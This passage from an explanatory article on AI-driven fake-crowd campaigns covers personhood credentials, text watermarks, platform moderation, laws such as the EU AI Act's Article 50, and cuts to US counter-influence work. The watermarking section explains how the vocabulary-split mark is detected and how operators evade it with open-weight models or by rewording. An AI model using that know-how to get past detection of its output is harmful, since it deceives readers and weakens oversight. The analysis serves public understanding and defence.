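Suppose Ana enrols with an organisation that issues such credentials. It checks that she is a real person who has not enrolled before. Her phone then generates a long random number, s, and the issuer signs it in a masked form, without seeing the number itself. When Ana joins a forum, her phone calculates a tag:

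tag = H(s, name of the forum)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can recover s from the tag. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag comes from a number the issuer signed, without revealing which one. The forum can therefore confirm that a unique enrolled person is joining without identifying her as Ana.

If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same tag and the forum can refuse the account. On a different site, the name in the formula changes, which changes the tag, so the two sites can't use their tags to link her accounts. A forum that wants to allow three pseudonyms per person can add a number from 1 to 3 to the formula.

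The cryptography protects users' privacy only after they have enrolled. To stop anyone enrolling twice, the issuer still has to compare each applicant with everyone else, using identity documents or biometric data. World ID, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, mainly uses a device that photographs people's irises. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company behind World ID to stop collecting such data in March 2024, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025. Even with a perfect scheme, an internet address or a distinctive writing style could identify a user.

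Exclusion is a problem even if the technology works. Refugees may lack documents, and some people have no smartphone or refuse to give biometric data. If a scheme covered 95% of a country's 50 million adults, a forum that required it would shut out 2.5 million of them. Mistaken bans would also last longer. Someone banned by mistake can now open another account, but a permanent ban on Ana's tag would prevent her from returning.

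The scheme also can't tell whether Ana uses her credential herself, so an operator could pay people to lend theirs. At an illustrative rent of €5 a month, 1,000 verified accounts would cost €5,000 a month, while 1,000 ordinary X accounts cost €13 at the NATO researchers' prices. The scheme would therefore make large fake crowds much more expensive, and a forum that banned rented tags would gradually use up the supply of willing lenders. But a wealthy client could still afford it, particularly if the lenders live in poor countries. The scheme would hardly affect cyborg propaganda, because its participants are real people with one account each.

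### Labels and hidden marks in text

Platforms' AI labels mostly cover realistic images, video and audio. Text is harder to label because copying a comment removes any information attached to the file, so any mark identifying it as AI-generated has to be in the words themselves.

In one common watermark design, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model picks more often from one of them. A person who doesn't know the key will pick from that half about 50% of the time. If the model does so 70% of the time, a 50-token comment will contain about 35 tokens from that half. A detector that flags comments with at least 35 would catch roughly half of the marked ones and wrongly flag about three of every 1,000 human ones. For a passage of 200 tokens, the chance that human text reaches 70% is less than one in 100 million.

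This is far better than Binoculars did on texts of the same length, but it works only if the model's maker adds the mark. An operator with an open-weight model can leave it out, and rewording the comment with another model can erase it. Very short or predictable comments also leave few word choices in which to hide the mark.

Honest users would therefore be labelled more often than covert operators. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a comment written in their second language would get a label, and readers tend to discount views they attribute to a machine. If labels became common, readers might also assume that an unlabelled comment came from a person.

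### Reach, votes and volunteers

A platform can leave a suspicious post up but show it to fewer people, or cancel the engagement that was promoting it. Reddit revokes 2 million inauthentic votes and prevents 23 million views of spam a day, according to PPC Land. Cancelling votes suits operations like the Mother-Child network, whose comments mainly served to promote other posts. These measures also do less harm than a ban when the platform makes a mistake, though users may never learn that the platform has hidden their posts.

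In the first quarter of 2026, Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and users' exposure to spam was 20% lower than a year earlier, according to The Star. The fall in exposure is better evidence that the systems are working than the number of posts and comments caught, though Reddit can only measure exposure to spam it eventually recognises.

Volunteer moderators removed more than 52% of the posts and comments taken down from Reddit in the second half of 2025. They know their forums well enough to notice outsiders promoting products, but Reddit has made this harder by letting users hide their posting history. The feature protects people from stalkers and harassment, but moderators told PPC Land that bot farms also use it. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company works to get brands cited by chatbots, told Bloomberg that some of her clients had become moderators themselves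 by creating their own forums.

On X, users can ask for a Community Note, a correction that appears under a post if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This works against false claims, but not against a campaign of comments like "About time", which contain no claim to correct.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws regulate AI companies, platforms or sellers, and only one of the four below was written specifically for bots that pass as people:

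| Law | Main duty | Applies since | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | tell people when they are dealing with AI, and mark AI output | 2 August 2026 | too recent to judge |
| EU Digital Services Act | large platforms must assess and reduce risks, including manipulation | August 2023 for the first large platforms | €120 million fine for X in December 2025 |
| California's bot disclosure law | bots must not pose as people to sell things or sway votes | July 2019 | few if any public cases |
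| US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews | businesses must not write, buy or sell fake reviews | October 2024 | warning letters to ten companies in December 2025 |

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to tell users they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add these marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

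Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for private, non-professional purposes are exempt, so ordinary users can get help with a comment without labelling it. But a campaign might argue that a participant who approves each comment with a tap has reviewed it. Kunst and colleagues see this gap in laws that distinguish only between humans and bots.

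Enforcement depends partly on national authorities, and Data Protection Report (2026) noted that most member states were not on track to name theirs by the August deadline. The EU's AI Office directly supervises systems built on general-purpose models and AI features inside the largest platforms, so enforcement in those cases does not have to wait for national authorities. According to the law firm Cobalt, the European Commission has also published guidelines, and companies can follow a voluntary code on marking AI content. A covert operator outside Europe will ignore these measures, but the provider of the chatbot it uses may comply with them.

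The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether fake or automated accounts could harm public debate or elections, and to take steps to reduce the risk. The European Commission fined X partly for selling its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone without a real identity check, and partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act also gives honest users some protection, because a platform that removes or demotes a post generally has to tell the user why and provide a way to complain.

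California's law comes closest to addressing automated astroturfing. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. But the law defines a bot as an account where nearly all activity is automated, so it doesn't cover a person who pastes in comments written by ChatGPT. A prosecutor would also have to identify the operator and prove intent, and the law doesn't require platforms to help.

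The Federal Trade Commission's rule prohibits reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist or never used the product, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. It also prohibits selling fake followers and views to buyers who want to exaggerate their importance for commercial purposes. Many of the sellers in the NATO study fit that description, but the rule doesn't cover most political comments and may be hard to enforce against sellers abroad.

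The US Federal Trade Commission has been more cautious about companies that make writing tools. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, whose AI service could generate detailed reviews from very little input. It cancelled the order in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The decision protects honest users of general writing tools, but it leaves the agency to pursue each fake reviewer separately.

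### Washington's retreat from foreign influence work

A law against hidden campaigns is of little use if nobody investigates them, and the US government has cut much of its work on foreign operations:

| Body | Former work | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's Global Engagement Center | exposed foreign propaganda | Congress did not extend its funding in December 2024, and the department later closed it |
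| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | investigated operations and shared information with platforms | the attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | helped states protect elections | about a third of its staff left, reportedly including more than a dozen who monitored foreign disinformation |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | tracked campaigns for the intelligence agencies | the intelligence director scaled it back in 2025 and moved its duties elsewhere |

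The Alliance for Securing Democracy called the Foreign Malign Influence Center the last federal body dedicated to this work. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time since Russia's 2016 operation, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

The administration said it was correcting abuses. In the order disbanding the FBI task force, quoted by Michigan Public, it said it wanted to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of "further weaponization". According to Lawfare, some Republicans and Elon Musk had accused the State Department's centre of censorship. The concern is real because a platform may feel unable to refuse when the FBI flags a post. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit about such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the government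 had gone too far. Rules on what officials may ask platforms to do would have addressed the concern without ending the investigations.

Some work on foreign election threats continued. The intelligence agencies named two officials to coordinate it for the 2026 elections, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. Two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also reported better access under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026).

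Sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) describe weaker federal cooperation with states and companies. CNN reported two days before the midterms that channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). CISA had run a war room for every federal election since 2018 but was largely absent this time, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

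Nobody has shown that the cuts let more operations succeed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that too many things influence voters for anyone to isolate the effect of one campaign. X and OpenAI kept finding foreign networks without the task force. But companies can't use a spy agency's sources or compel a bank to hand over payment records, and the 2024 case against the Russian bot farm combined platform data with a government investigation.

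### Anonymous speech and disclosure

Anonymity protects people who would suffer for what they say, such as an employee who criticises a local employer or an exile with family at home. In 1995 the US Supreme Court overturned a fine that Ohio had imposed on Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. AI-assisted speech can be defended on similar grounds, because a chatbot can help people who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language to take part in arguments that fluent writers would otherwise dominate. Requiring them to label every comment as AI-assisted would encourage others to dismiss what they say.

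The case for disclosure is that readers can't judge how much independent support comments show unless they know who organised them. American courts have accepted this reasoning for political advertising. In 2010 the Supreme Court let corporations spend freely on election messages but upheld the requirement to disclose who paid for them.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because readers mainly need to know about the organiser, not McIntyre's name or the software she used. Kunst and colleagues propose treating the companies that coordinate such posts like political action committees, which have to reveal their funding. They also propose giving researchers access to platform data and penalising platforms that amplify coordinated synthetic content.

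A rule requiring organisers of coordinated campaigns to register needs a threshold, since five neighbours who agree to comment on a road plan are also coordinating. US law has one for political committees, which generally have to register once they raise or spend more than $1,000 in a year on federal elections. A similar limit could exempt the neighbours and still cover a paid campaign. The rule would also have to exempt participants, because a public list of everyone who posted would expose the people anonymity is meant to protect. A foreign intelligence service would never register, but a domestic company with clients, contracts and a bank account would risk much more by hiding.
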